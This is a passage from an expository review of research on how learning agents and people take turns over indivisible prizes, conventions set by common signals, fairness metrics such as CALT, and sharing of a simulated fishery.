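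The motive may also have much of its effect early in training. By the end, the agents' reward from apples was far larger than the reputation penalty, so Hughes and colleagues think the penalty mainly helps a group discover cleaning. Discovery is difficult when the river starts out saturated, because it needs a lot of cleaning before the first apple grows. Willis and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with an agent that had already learned to clean and harvest alone. Selfish agents trained from that starting point still cleaned when they had to share the river, although they typically waited until it was dirtier than cooperative agents would allow. Selfish learners therefore fail partly because learning is difficult, as they do in Externality Mushrooms.

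Even so, the researchers gave the agents more than a general wish for a good reputation. They also chose cleaning as the way to earn it and gave every agent a measure of cleaning from the start. The 2025 paper lists this shared standard as a limitation. It also describes earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2019), who let the strength of such motives evolve. Altruistic motives didn't evolve when an agent's success depended only on its own reward, but they could when group members' success was tied together.

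## Learning to alternate over one indivisible prize

Agents that take turns cleaning a river still have apples to split afterwards, but agents competing for a prize that only one can hold can share it only by settling who wins each round. Human strangers playing for a few cents often find a pattern for sharing wins within a few dozen rounds. Simple learning agents have needed far more practice, and groups of them have often alternated less than agents that move at random.

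### People who can see each other coming

Hawkins and Goldstone studied this problem with a game they called the Battle of the Exes in *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments* (2016). Two former partners take their coffee breaks at the same time in a town with one good café and one average one. They enjoy their coffee only if they go to different cafés.

In the experiment, the average café paid 1 cent, and the good one paid 2 cents at low stakes or 4 cents at high stakes. Players who met at the same café earned nothing. The good café is an indivisible prize, but a player who gives it up still earns 1 cent at the average one, unlike a robot that yields the charging point and gets nothing.

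Players who can't coordinate waste most of the high-stakes rounds. In the symmetric equilibrium of a single round, each player goes to the good café with probability 0.8. Each earns an average of 0.8 cents at either café, and they choose different cafés only 32 percent of the time. If they alternate instead, each averages 2.5 cents a round.

Hawkins and Goldstone recruited 284 pairs online to play 50 or 60 rounds of a game. In one version, both players picked a café before the round and could not change course. In the other, they steered avatars across a screen, watched each other approach and could change direction at any moment.

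| Stakes and version | Rounds without a tie | Fairness | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, fixed choice | 70% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Low, free to turn | 84% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| High, fixed choice | 69% | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| High, free to turn | 84% | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Fairness here is the less successful player's number of visits to the good café divided by the other player's. Unpredictability measures how hard it is to guess a round's result from earlier rounds, so a settled pattern scores low.

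Ties fell by about half when players could see each other coming. The division was also fairer at high stakes, but the difference at low stakes may be due to chance. When both players headed for the good café, one of them often turned away before they met, because turning away earned 1 cent and a tie earned nothing. Players who could not change their choice learned of a conflict only when it was too late to avoid it.

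In the early rounds, high-stakes players held out longer than low-stakes players before one gave way. After about a fifth of the game, they gave way sooner, and their results became more predictable. Hawkins and Goldstone suggest that people can settle each round as it comes when stakes are low, but that higher stakes give them a stronger reason to build a lasting pattern. Some pairs used the good café's random position on the screen as a signal instead of taking turns, especially when choices were fixed.

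Wins can alternate without a convention. *Human and macaque pairs employ different coordination strategies* describes two macaques whose turn-taking looked much like that of people. But in each round the faster animal nearly always chose its own preferred colour, and the slower one, which could see that choice, tended to follow, so the order of wins depended on who moved first.

### Learners that need far more practice

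In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (2020, first presented in 2018), Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla had pairs of artificial agents play both versions of the game. The agents used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each situation. Each agent knew the result of the previous round.

With fixed choices, pairs of learning agents could always learn to take turns, but only with a discount factor above 0.995 and more than 100,000 rounds of practice. People needed about 25 rounds. Being able to change direction had helped people, but the learning agents did worse with it. Seeing a rival approach is of little use to an agent that hasn't yet learned what the approach means. The agents learned to put off the decision by switching back and forth endlessly, so the researchers had to limit the length of a round.

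Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla then changed how the agents valued their rewards. An agent's adjusted reward was

U = r − α max(0, R′ − R) − β max(0, R − R′)

where *r* is its reward in this round, *R* is its total over the last two rounds and *R′* is the other agent's total. They called the adjustment loss aversion when α was larger than β. With α at 0.5 and β at 0, turn-taking appeared sooner, and it became possible in the version where agents could change direction.

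The adjustment can work because it makes monopoly worse for the loser than a standoff, without penalising alternation. Suppose the good café is worth 4 and the average one 1, and rewards are totalled over the current round and the one before it. If agent A always gets the good café, the totals are 8 and 2, and B's adjusted reward is 1 − 3 = −2. B does better by blocking A, which gives it an adjusted reward of −1.5 in the first collision and 0 in every later one. If the agents alternate, both have totals of 5 and neither is penalised. A comparison over a single round would penalise alternation too, because one agent is behind in every round.

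This is the dislike of being behind that Hughes and colleagues tried in Clean Up and Harvest, not loss aversion in the usual sense. In economics, loss aversion means feeling a loss more strongly than an equal gain, measured from some reference point. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) models it by giving losses 2.25 times the weight of gains. If the reference point is what an agent expects to get, this kind of loss aversion leaves monopoly stable, because an agent that expects the average café every day and gets it has lost nothing. In Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's version, comparison with the other agent breaks the monopoly.

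In *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020) brought agents much closer to human speed by giving them a reflex. A learning system chose a café based on the last result, and the reflex steered the agents apart when they came near each other. In games of 50 or 60 rounds, these pairs collected 86 to 88 percent of the possible reward, slightly more than people did. Pairs with only the learning system collected about 45 percent.

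Freire and colleagues tuned the agents' settings to fit the human data, which makes the agents' match with people less impressive. The reflex prevents collisions but doesn't determine which agent should yield. Some pairs learned to take turns, while in others the same agent kept winning.

### Measuring who wins when

The Honey-Jar Game extends the contest to larger groups. Papadopoulos and colleagues formerly called it the Multi-agent Battle of the Exes, but unlike in the two-player game, an agent that yields gets nothing. They describe the players as bear cubs around a jar of honey with a narrow opening. Each cub starts two moves from the jar and can see where the others stand, and the round ends as soon as at least one cub reaches the jar.

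Researchers usually judge the result by efficiency, here the share of all possible reward that the group collects, and by some measure of fairness. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a reward fairness score that divides the lowest total reward by the highest, leaving out agents that earned nothing. The following invented patterns show why these scores can't identify turn-taking. In each, three agents play for a very long time and exactly one wins each round.

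| Pattern | Efficiency | Reward fairness | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, A, B, C … | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A random winner each round | 1 | about 1 | 0.53 |
| A wins the first third of the rounds, B the next, C the last | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| A wins every round | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

Even a monopoly gets a perfect fairness score because the calculation leaves out the two agents that earn nothing. Including them would reveal the monopoly, but not the long blocks of wins.

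The last column is a score that Papadopoulos and colleagues designed for this purpose. It compares the results with perfect alternation, or strict rotation. To calculate it, they slide a window of *n* rounds along the record, one round at a time, score each window and take the average. The window score for their main measure, CALT (short for complete alternation), is

[Σ (n − Y) / (n(n − 1))] × (f / τ)²

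Here *Y* is the number of agents that reach the jar in a round, and the sum runs over the rounds in the window. *f* is the number of agents that reach the jar at least once in the window, and *τ* is the total number of arrivals. The part in square brackets falls when agents tie, and the rest falls when some agents arrive repeatedly.

Papadopoulos and colleagues work through six rounds with three agents: A, B, C, {A, B}, C, A, where the braces mark a tie.

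| Window | Part that falls with ties | (f / τ)² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6/6 | (3/3)² = 1 | 1 |
| B, C, {A, B} | 5/6 | (3/4)² = 0.5625 | 0.469 |
| C, {A, B}, C | 5/6 | (3/4)² = 0.5625 | 0.469 |
| {A, B}, C, A | 5/6 | (3/4)² = 0.5625 | 0.469 |

The average is 0.602. The third window shows a weakness in the score. C wins twice there and neither A nor B wins alone, yet CALT treats the window like its neighbours because it counts a tie as an arrival for both agents. A stricter measure in the same family credits only agents that win alone exactly once, and it scores the third window at 0.

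CALT also gives higher scores to regular alternation than to sequences that are fair in other ways. The more even sequence that Kuzmics and colleagues derived for very patient players (A, B, B, A, B, A, A, B …) would score only about 0.75, because the same player sometimes wins twice in a row.

### A faster score that can miss long blocks

Sliding a window over the record is slow for large groups. A companion paper, *Temporal Fair Division in Multi-Agent Systems* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026), proposes a faster measure, rotational periodicity, which averages two scores for each agent. The frequency score compares the agent's number of lone wins with an equal share, and the rhythm score compares its average wait between wins with the ideal of *n* − 1 rounds.

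One example compares two sequences of eight rounds, listed by the winner of each round: A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B and A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A. Each agent wins four times in both sequences, so efficiency, reward fairness and the frequency score are all 1. The rhythm score is 1 for the steady first sequence and 0.78 for the uneven second one.

That difference disappears in a longer run. If the uneven sequence continues, each agent waits two rounds, then none, then two again, for an average of one round, which is the ideal. The average is also one round with longer blocks. If two agents take turns winning 100 rounds in a row, each waits 0 rounds 99 times and 100 rounds once. Over a long run, the average wait depends almost entirely on how many times an agent wins, which the frequency score already measures. CALT would be about 0.26 for the 100-round blocks.

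In the experiments with learning agents, the faster measure ranked the results almost exactly as CALT did and took 6 to 20 times less computing time. It therefore works as a quick check for agents that have stopped winning alone, but it can't rule out that each agent holds the prize for long stretches.

### What random play achieves

Even agents that move at random spread their wins around to some extent, so Papadopoulos and colleagues used random play as a chance floor. In this version of the game, each agent moves or waits with equal probability at every step. With two agents, one arrives alone in 81.5 percent of rounds and they tie in the rest. A window of two rounds can then turn out in four ways:

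| Result of two rounds | Chance | CALT |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent wins alone once | 33% | 1 |
| The same agent wins alone twice | 33% | 0.25 |
| One lone win and one tie | 30% | 0.22 |
| Two ties | 3% | 0 |

The expected score is about 0.48, and 10,000 simulated rounds gave 0.486. This baseline falls as the group grows because ties become more common. With ten random agents, only 19 percent of rounds have a lone winner, and CALT is 0.111.

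The CALT score has to be read together with efficiency, because agents can score below the floor without wasting the prize. If one of two agents always takes the prize, the outcome is perfectly efficient but has a CALT of 0.25.

### Learners that alternate less than chance

Papadopoulos and colleagues trained groups of two to ten Q-learning agents, each with its own table of estimates. The agents began by choosing randomly 90 percent of the time and had almost stopped exploring three quarters of the way through. Training lasted from 1,000 rounds for two agents to 385,281 rounds for ten. One type of agent saw only everyone's position, while the other also knew who had won the previous round. With a tie payoff of 1/*n* of the prize, their CALT scores were:

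| Agents | Without memory | With memory of the last winner | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.315 | 0.322 | 0.486 |
| 3 | 0.134 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| 5 | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.243 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 0.111 |

All the learners scored below random play. During training, CALT rose at first and then fell as the agents explored less. The agents were therefore losing turn-taking that had come about by chance.

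The usual scores looked better, at least for fairness. For the agents without memory, they were:

| Agents | Efficiency, learners | Efficiency, random play | Reward fairness, learners | Reward fairness, random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.666 | 0.818 | 0.490 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 0.517 | 0.866 | 0.921 | 0.972 |
| 5 | 0.457 | 0.727 | 0.963 | 0.954 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.526 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 10 | 0.409 | 0.443 | 0.989 | 0.913 |

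Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the usual scores hide the learners' failure to alternate. Reward fairness does hide it in groups of three or more, but comparing efficiency with that of random play reveals it, because the learners collected less than random agents at every group size.

With two agents, a tie earns neither agent a reward, so an efficiency of 0.666 means that a third of the rounds had no single winner. The companion paper describes this result as a monopoly, but that description must be incomplete, since a monopoly from the start would have an efficiency of 1.

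In the largest group, the main problem was crowding. Another score in the CALT family multiplies the share of rounds with a lone winner by the share of agents that reach the jar within a window. Ten agents without memory scored 0.014, so lone wins made up at most about 14 percent of rounds. The group still collected 41 percent of the possible reward, so at least two thirds of what it collected came from ties. This resembles the pattern in which the same two of three robots collide at the charging point every round.

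### What memory can and can't explain

Knowing the last winner hardly mattered in groups of up to five, but it tripled CALT in groups of ten. Papadopoulos and colleagues see this as a modest benefit of memory, but in the companion paper they point to a different possibility. Agents with memory have many more situations to learn about, and the share they never encounter grows as the group grows to ten. They may have played more randomly because they had learned less, and random play scores higher.

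Memory also lets agents represent a policy of strict rotation. If they know the last winner, A can take its turn after C wins, B after A and C after B. Agents without memory see only positions, which are the same at the start of every round. Once they stop exploring and their estimates settle, they have no basis for choosing differently in the next round. They could share the wins only by continuing to randomise or change their policies. Papadopoulos and colleagues state that both types of agent could represent strict rotation, but this is correct only for agents that know the last winner.

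The agents with memory are therefore the fairer test of whether independent learners discover turn-taking, and they also failed. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested three deep Q-network agents, which scored 0.126, compared with 0.134 for agents with tables and 0.359 for random play. But they ran this test without memory and for only 4,721 rounds, so it is weak evidence about whether a more powerful learner could find a rotation.

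### Does a more divisible prize change the result?

Changing only what colliding agents receive gives something close to a direct test of divisibility. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran every group with two tie payoffs. Each tied agent got either 1/*n* of the prize or 1/*n*², and a collision of the whole group always paid nothing. With two agents, every tie involves the whole group, so the comparison starts at three. For agents with memory, the results were:

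| Agents | Tie payoff at 1/*n* | CALT | Tie payoff at 1/*n*² | CALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33.3 | 0.142 | 11.1 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.062 | 4 | 0.063 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 0.047 | 1.6 | 0.047 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.048 | 1 | 0.048 |

Penalizing collisions much more heavily changed CALT by less than 0.004. Most of the changes were in the expected direction, with slightly more alternation when ties earned a smaller reward, but they were tiny compared with the gap between the agents and random play.

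In the companion paper, Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a prize that could be split without loss. If *k* agents arrived together, each got 1/*k* of it, even when the whole group collided. With two agents, CALT fell from 0.315 to 0.230. It fell by 9.8 percent with three agents, by 0.2 percent with eight and by almost nothing with ten.

The drop for two agents fits the theory. Under the new rule, agents that collide each get half the prize instead of nothing, and half is the payoff at which turn-taking becomes unnecessary.

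Papadopoulos and colleagues take the small changes in larger groups as evidence that the failure doesn't depend on the reward rule. Their experiments support this for the learners tested, but are weak evidence that divisibility doesn't matter for turn-taking in general. The agents never learned to rotate under any rule, so the experiments couldn't show whether a softer collision would tempt an agent to break a rotation. Theory also predicts little difference between 1/*n* and 1/*n*² for patient agents, and these learners had a discount factor of 0.999, far above what rotation required under either payoff in the three-robot example.

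Once the prize can be split, a CALT score below that of random play is also no longer a sign of failure. If all ten agents arrive together in every round and each gets a tenth, CALT is 0 even though the group wastes nothing and nobody waits.

Divisibility had a much larger effect on the reward lost to crowding. Ten random agents behave the same under every rule, but they collect 44 percent of the possible reward when ties yield 1/*n* and 22 percent when ties yield 1/*n*². If the prize splits without loss, they collect all of it whenever at least one agent arrives. Agents that can't learn to take turns therefore collect much more when the prize is divisible, even if divisibility doesn't change their behavior.

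A better test would start with agents that already take turns and then raise the reward for ties. If they stopped taking turns only when that reward was high, this would confirm that divisibility affects whether turn-taking lasts, separately from whether agents can discover it.

### Why the learners don't find a rotation

Papadopoulos and colleagues offer four explanations. One is that the reward for letting another agent win comes too late. The agent that waits gets nothing in that round, and its own turn may be up to nine rounds away in a group of ten. Even with a high discount factor, it has to connect that later win with its earlier decision to wait.

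The agents also learn at the same time, so each faces rivals that keep changing. They all stop exploring on the same schedule, and may keep whatever habits they have at that point. If everyone else rushes to the jar, a single agent gains nothing by waiting. The rise and fall of CALT during training fits this explanation, but Papadopoulos and colleagues didn't test it by having agents stop exploring at different times.

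The third explanation is that these agents can only move or wait, so they can't signal that they expect their turn, as people can. Papadopoulos and colleagues add that in larger groups, knowing one previous winner isn't enough to tell whose turn it is. But it is enough if the order is fixed, since each agent only has to know whom it follows. Agreeing on the order is harder. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) avoids this problem by having a mediator choose who leads.

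Finally, each agent pursues the largest reward for itself and disrupts what the others are learning. This alone can't explain the failure, because self-interested agents can sustain a rotation once they have one.

Too little training may also be part of the reason. The pairs in the Honey-Jar Game played 1,000 rounds, about a hundredth of the number Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla reported as necessary for reliable turn-taking in the Battle of the Exes. The games differ, and pilot runs with other training lengths showed similar trends, but the result doesn't show that pairs would never learn to alternate. The larger groups trained for longer but also faced a harder problem.

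The experiments used one set of learning parameters, and the companion paper reports averages over only two random seeds. Apart from the small check with neural networks, all the agents learned independently with lookup tables. Papadopoulos and colleagues so present the results as a documented failure of simple learners, and leave open whether joint training, communication or rewards for fairness would do better. They also did not have agents compare their rewards with a rival's, a method that had sped up turn-taking in pairs.

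### Hawks and doves at a crossing

Two neural-network agents can also avoid collisions without taking turns. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two deep Q-networks to cross a 64-by-64 grid. The agents' paths met head-on in one set-up and at a right angle in the other. Each agent got a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step.

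The starting positions were symmetric, but the agents learned different roles. One went straight to its target, while the other stepped aside when they met head-on or waited for the first to pass when their paths crossed. The agent that happened to find the reward first became the one that went straight.

An agent's reward is highest when it goes straight and the other gives way, a little lower when it gives way itself, and by far the lowest when the two collide. When one goes straight and the other gives way, neither gains by switching roles alone, as in the monopoly at the charging point. Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this to the hawk-dove game. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) points out that in a single contest a hawk, which always fights, can never do worse than its opponent, because it ties with another hawk and beats a dove. But a dove facing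 a hawk loses less than it would by fighting.

The fixed roles are less unequal than a monopoly over honey. Both agents reach their targets, and the one that yields loses only a few steps, so turn-taking has less inequality to correct. The agents also saw only several recent frames, which showed how the other agent was moving but not who had given way in earlier crossings. Like the cubs without memory, they had no basis for taking turns from one episode to the next, and a stable division into hawk and dove was the simplest way to avoid a crash.

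## Common signals and conventions that assign turns

To take turns, agents have to settle whose turn it is. Identical learners have nothing to tell them apart, and in the Honey-Jar Game they alternated less than agents that moved at random. Agents did take turns in Clean Up, but researchers had built a concern for reputation into their rewards. Agents can also use a signal they all see, such as a clock, and learn whose turn goes with each reading.

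### A light that tells each robot what to do

Suppose the two robots at the charging point can see a light that turns red or blue at random each round. Robot A claims the socket on red and yields on blue, and robot B does the opposite. On red, A expects B to yield, so A gets 10 by claiming. B expects A to claim, so B would lose 2 by claiming too. Neither robot gains by ignoring the light, and each averages 5 per round without collisions.

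Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each agent has a rule that links what it sees to what it does, and no agent can raise its average reward by changing its own rule while the others keep theirs. For example, a driver has a reason to stop at a red light even when no police are around, because drivers on the cross street have a green light and expect the road to be clear.

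The colour has no connection to the socket and matters only because each robot expects the other to respond to it. If the robots instead chose independently at random in a single round, each would claim the socket with probability 5/6 in equilibrium and earn nothing on average. The light doesn't guarantee sharing, though. Both robots could ignore it and let A win every round, since every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium.

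### Learning which signal means whose turn

Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, showed how agents can give such a signal a meaning by themselves. Their agents transmit over radio channels, and if two use the same channel at once, both transmissions fail. A channel is therefore an indivisible prize. At every step, all agents see the same number, drawn at random from *K* possible values. Each agent keeps a table with one row per value and follows these steps:

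1. At the start, it writes a random channel in every row.
2. When a value comes up, it transmits on the channel in that row. If the row is empty, it listens to a random channel instead.
3. If the transmission succeeds, it leaves the row unchanged. If it collides, it empties the row with a fixed probability, such as one half.
4. If it was listening and the channel was free, it writes that channel in the row.

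With a single channel, all agents at first transmit whenever a given value of the signal appears. They collide and drop out at random until one remains, and that agent keeps the value permanently. If the last few drop out together, all the agents detect a free channel and start again. For one channel and one value, Cigler and Faltings proved that the expected time to find a winner grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of agents.

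Each value ends up as a small monopoly. Agents share the channel only because different agents win different values, so a fair division needs many values. Cigler and Faltings measured fairness with the Jain index, which is 1 when all agents get the same amount and 1/*N* when one of *N* agents gets everything. For *C* channels, they calculated it as

J = CK / (CK + N − C)

For five robots and one charging point, this gives:

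| Number of signal values | Jain index | Chance that a given robot wins no value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 7 (days of the week) | 0.64 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.96 | almost 0 |

Adding signal values makes the division fairer but slower to learn, because the agents have to settle each value separately. They can also make it fairer without adding values if agents that already hold many values are quicker to drop out after a collision.

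Cigler and Faltings also tested two general learning methods that are proven to converge to correlated equilibria but don't use the signal. In every run, some agents ended up keeping the channels permanently. This is consistent with the proofs, because such a monopoly is also a correlated equilibrium.

The scheme has also worked outside simulation. Cigler and Faltings describe a wireless network in which devices used the transmitted data as the signal. The devices achieved two to three times the throughput of a standard protocol in which devices transmit at random.

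### When the better-off agent steps back

Agents can also arrange turns by comparing what they have earned. Nowé, Parent and Verbeeck (2001), in *Social Agents Playing a Periodical Policy*, proposed an early method of this kind. At the charging point, it would work roughly like this:

1. The robots learn independently until they settle into a pattern, such as A winning every round.
2. They tell each other how much they have earned.
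3. A is ahead, so it stops claiming for a period.
4. B learns to use the free socket and catches up.
5. The robots compare their earnings again, and whichever is ahead steps back.

The result is a periodic policy, which moves between equilibria instead of staying at one that favors a single agent. The robots need to communicate only occasionally, but they have to detect when a pattern has settled. They also have to aim for equal earnings, since a selfish robot in A's position would keep claiming. *Coordinated exploration in conflicting multi stage games* extended periodic policies to tasks with a sequence of decisions.

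Vrancx, Verbeeck and Nowé (2010), in *Taking Turns in General Sum Markov Games*, gave the comparison to a separate program called a dispatcher. They divided play into episodes, each ending when the environment returns to a chosen state. The method then repeats four steps:

1. The dispatcher finds the agent with the lowest average reward so far.
2. It sends every agent the same index number, which stands for that agent's goal.
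3. Each agent acts on the policy it keeps for that number.
4. At the end of the episode, all agents receive the reward that the favored agent earned, and they update that policy.

The group learns one joint policy for each member and switches among these policies. The agents don't need to know whose reward they are working for, or even that others exist. But they all work for the favored agent during each episode, so this method lets cooperative agents divide benefits but doesn't solve the problem for selfish ones.

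### A clock for a shared fishery

A common signal can help agents share a divisible stock as well as resources that can't be split, such as radio channels and charging points. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021) tested this in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, using groups of 2 to 64 agents in a simulated fishery.

At each step, an agent chooses a fishing effort between 0 and 1. If *E* is the group's total effort and *S* is the size at which an unfished stock settles, the group catches a fraction *E*/(2*S*) of the fish, up to the whole stock. The agents split the catch in proportion to their effort. If *w* fish remain, the stock at the next step is

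w · e^(1 − w/S)

Each agent sees only its own last effort, its own last catch and a number. In one condition, the number counts from 1 to *N* repeatedly, starting at a random point in each episode, and has no connection to the fish. In the baseline, the number never changes, so it carries no information.

The agents learned independently with PPO for up to 5,000 episodes. An episode ended after 500 steps or when the fish had almost run out, and Danassis and colleagues repeated each setting eight times. They also varied the size of the stock. On their scale, a stock above 1 survives even if all agents always fish at full effort. Some of the results were:

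| Agents | Stock size | Steps fished, no signal | Steps fished, signal | Total catch, no signal | Total catch, signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 122 | 112 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 11 | 491 | 5 | 160 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 500 | 500 | 200 | 291 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 500 | 500 | 1,046 | 1,051 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 71 | 500 | 34 | 197 |
| 64 | 0.9 | 53 | 500 | 101 | 1,517 |

The signal widened the range of stock sizes that groups could fish sustainably by 46 percent on average. It helped most when fish were scarce and the group was large. When fish were plentiful, it made little difference, and pairs of agents sometimes caught slightly less with it.

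Danassis and colleagues report that the signal raised the total catch by 258 percent on average in groups of 8 or more. The median gain was about 19 percent. The average is much higher because four of the 44 settings account for three quarters of it. In those four, the groups without a signal quickly ran out of fish or caught very little.

When fish were scarce, the signal also sped up learning by 13 percent on average and by up to 53 percent. When fish were plentiful, learning took about 14 percent longer with the signal.

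The signal hardly changed fairness in the fishery, where the Jain index was above 0.97 in every setting, with or without it. Agents can split fish by quantity, so groups without a signal already got nearly equal catches by all fishing at once. The signal mainly protected the fish stock, whereas with radio channels it made the division fairer.

The agents achieved this without communication, payments, altered rewards or a new learning algorithm. But when Danassis and colleagues used DDPG, another common algorithm, the agents never learned to fish sustainably, even with the signal.

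### How a clock divides a stock over time

In one group of four, agents 1 and 3 learned to fish when the clock showed 1 or 3, and agents 2 and 4 when it showed 2 or 4. In a comparable group that fished sustainably without the clock, all four agents fished at every step with about 40 percent effort. Two agents with a three-step clock learned to take turns fishing on the first two steps and to rest on the third, which gave the fish time to recover.

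These patterns show that turn-taking emerged, but not that it raised the catch. In the four-agent setting, groups caught 187 on average with the signal and 179 without it, a difference that may be due to chance.

In this model, the catch depends only on the group's total effort, so eight agents at a quarter effort catch as much as two agents at full effort. A divisible stock doesn't require turns, but turns can make the total effort easier to control.

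With eight agents and a stock size of 0.4, the fishery's equations imply that six agents fishing at full effort catch every fish in a single step. If each agent independently fishes at full effort a quarter of the time, six or more agents fish together in only 0.4 percent of steps, but there is an 88 percent chance that this happens at least once in 500 steps. If a clock instead assigns two agents to each step, six agents never fish together.

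The signal saved the fishery in this setting, but the trained groups with the signal caught an average of 160 per episode, far below the roughly 410 they could have caught if two agents had fished at a time.

The agents don't need to know the size of their group. With 32 agents, Danassis and colleagues tried clocks with 16, 23, 32, 41 and 48 values, and all five raised the catch substantially. The longest clock worked best, possibly because it left room for more periods of rest.

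It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the agents sharing a clock. An agent that sees so little may benefit from any clock, even a private one, that lets it vary its effort over time. A control that gave each agent its own clock, out of step with the others, would separate the two effects.

The clock's success also seems to conflict with the Honey-Jar Game, where agents that knew the last winner had a common signal but still didn't take turns. One likely reason is that the last winner, unlike a clock, depends on what the agents do. If one agent keeps winning, the signal never changes, so the others get no practice at responding to a different signal. But the two experiments also used different learners and resources, and nobody has tested a clock in the Honey-Jar Game with the same agents.

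### Newcomers and forgotten turns

Once agents have divided up the turns, a newcomer has none. Cigler and Faltings started with a quarter of the agents and added the others one by one. When newcomers to a single channel tried to transmit on every value of the common signal, the last quarter to join ended up with about 4.5 times as much access as the first quarter. When newcomers tried only a fair share of the values, the last quarter ended up with about a fifth as much access as the first, because newcomers collided on every value they tried, while each established agent collided on only a few.

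An agent that loses its table after a restart causes similar trouble. With 32 agents, one channel and a signal with 32 values, a restart chance of about 1 in 1,000 per round cut throughput to about 37 percent, the level that agents reach by transmitting at random with the right frequency. When the signal had 160 values, a chance of only 1 in 10,000 was enough. More values make the division fairer, but they give a restarted agent more turns to relearn and disrupt.

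A newcomer can avoid some of these collisions by first learning the other agents' habits. *Learning Sharing Behaviors with Arbitrary Numbers of Agents* (Metcalf, Theobald and Apostoloff, 2018) tested this in a game where agents build a tower, which collapses if two of them place a block at once. An agent can pass, announce that it wants to place a block, or place one. The learner watched passive, aggressive and erratic agents play, learned to predict their next moves and used the predictions to take its own turns. It had an easier task than most newcomers, because the other agents followed fixed rules and it knew in advance which type each one was.

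### Signals that agents misread

Cigler and Faltings found that their scheme tolerated a fairly noisy signal. Throughput dropped only when each agent saw a wrong value about 10 percent of the time. But these agents follow the scheme whether or not it is in their interest. Errors can give a selfish agent a reason to stop following the signal.

Suppose each of the two robots independently misreads the light 10 percent of the time, so they disagree about its colour in 18 percent of rounds. When one robot believes it should yield, there is an 18 percent chance that the other is yielding too. If it claims anyway, it gains 10 when the other yields and loses 2 when they collide. Its average gain is 0.16, so it does better by ignoring the light. The convention holds only if each robot misreads the light less than about 9 percent of the time. If each robot lost 10 in a collision instead of 2, it would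 do better by following the light at any error rate below one half.

### Agents with unequal needs

A clock assigns turns without regard to who needs them. The dispatcher of Vrancx and colleagues assigns them according to what agents have earned, but equalising earnings can reduce the total. Suppose a charge is worth 10 to robot A and 5 to robot B. If they alternate, they average 5 and 2.5 per round. Their earnings are equal if B gets two turns for every one of A's, and both then average 3.3. B earns more than it did by alternating, but the total falls from 7.5 to 6.7.

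A robot also has a reason to report less than it earned, since the dispatcher gives more turns to robots that report low earnings. Vrancx and colleagues suggest that groups with untrustworthy members would need rules that make honesty worthwhile, or some way to punish uncooperative agents.

### Agents that ignore their turn

The light works for two robots because a robot that claims out of turn loses 2. With soft collisions, the robots follow the light only if they value future rounds enough, as with any other rotation.

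The losses from collisions may not deter a stubborn agent if the others are programmed to give way. Suppose one of five robots follows the channel-sharing scheme but never drops out, while the others each drop out of a collision half the time. The stubborn robot wins each signal value after about 3.5 collisions on average. If it loses 2 per collision, it loses about 7 in total and then gets 10 every time that value comes up. Cigler and Faltings designed the scheme for cooperative agents. They note that an agent can bully the others when using the resource has no cost, and point to separate work in which a cost of use makes rational agents indifferent between claiming and yielding.

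Turn-taking is even less protected in the fishery, because an agent that fishes out of turn doesn't collide with anyone and, as in the orchard, bears only part of the later loss. Danassis and colleagues note that agents who care only about the current step would all fish at full effort. Such agents would have no reason to wait, even if a clock showed them whose turn it was.

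## Theft, barter and bargaining over goods that can be held and split

An apple on an open tree is a common-pool resource, but it becomes a private good once an agent picks it and can keep it. Agents with private goods have no shared stock to protect. Each could keep what it has, but agents sometimes let others take from them, and they can learn to trade. When they have to agree on how to split something, they may settle on equal or very unequal shares.

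### Why a holder may let others take

Suppose an agent holds goods worth 16 to it, and a newcomer arrives with nothing. Guarding any one item takes time and effort that the holder values at 3. The newcomer values the goods the same way and takes only what the holder would not guard.

| What the agent holds | Value of each item | Items it gives up | Total value to both agents afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
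| Four apples, each worth less than the one before | 9, 4, 2, 1 | 2 | 26 |
| Four items of equal value | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 16 |
| One item that can't be split | 16 | 0 | 16 |

In the first case, the fourth apple is worth 1 to the holder and the third is worth 2, so the holder would lose more by guarding either one than by letting it be taken. The second apple is worth 4, so the holder guards it. Each agent ends up with two apples, which are together worth 13 to it.

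In the other two cases, the holder gives up everything or nothing. It gives up all four equal items if guarding each one reduces its payoff by more than 4, and none if the reduction is smaller. It gives up the single item only if guarding it reduces its payoff by more than 16. The holder gives up part of what it has only if the goods can be split and each additional unit is worth less to it than the last.

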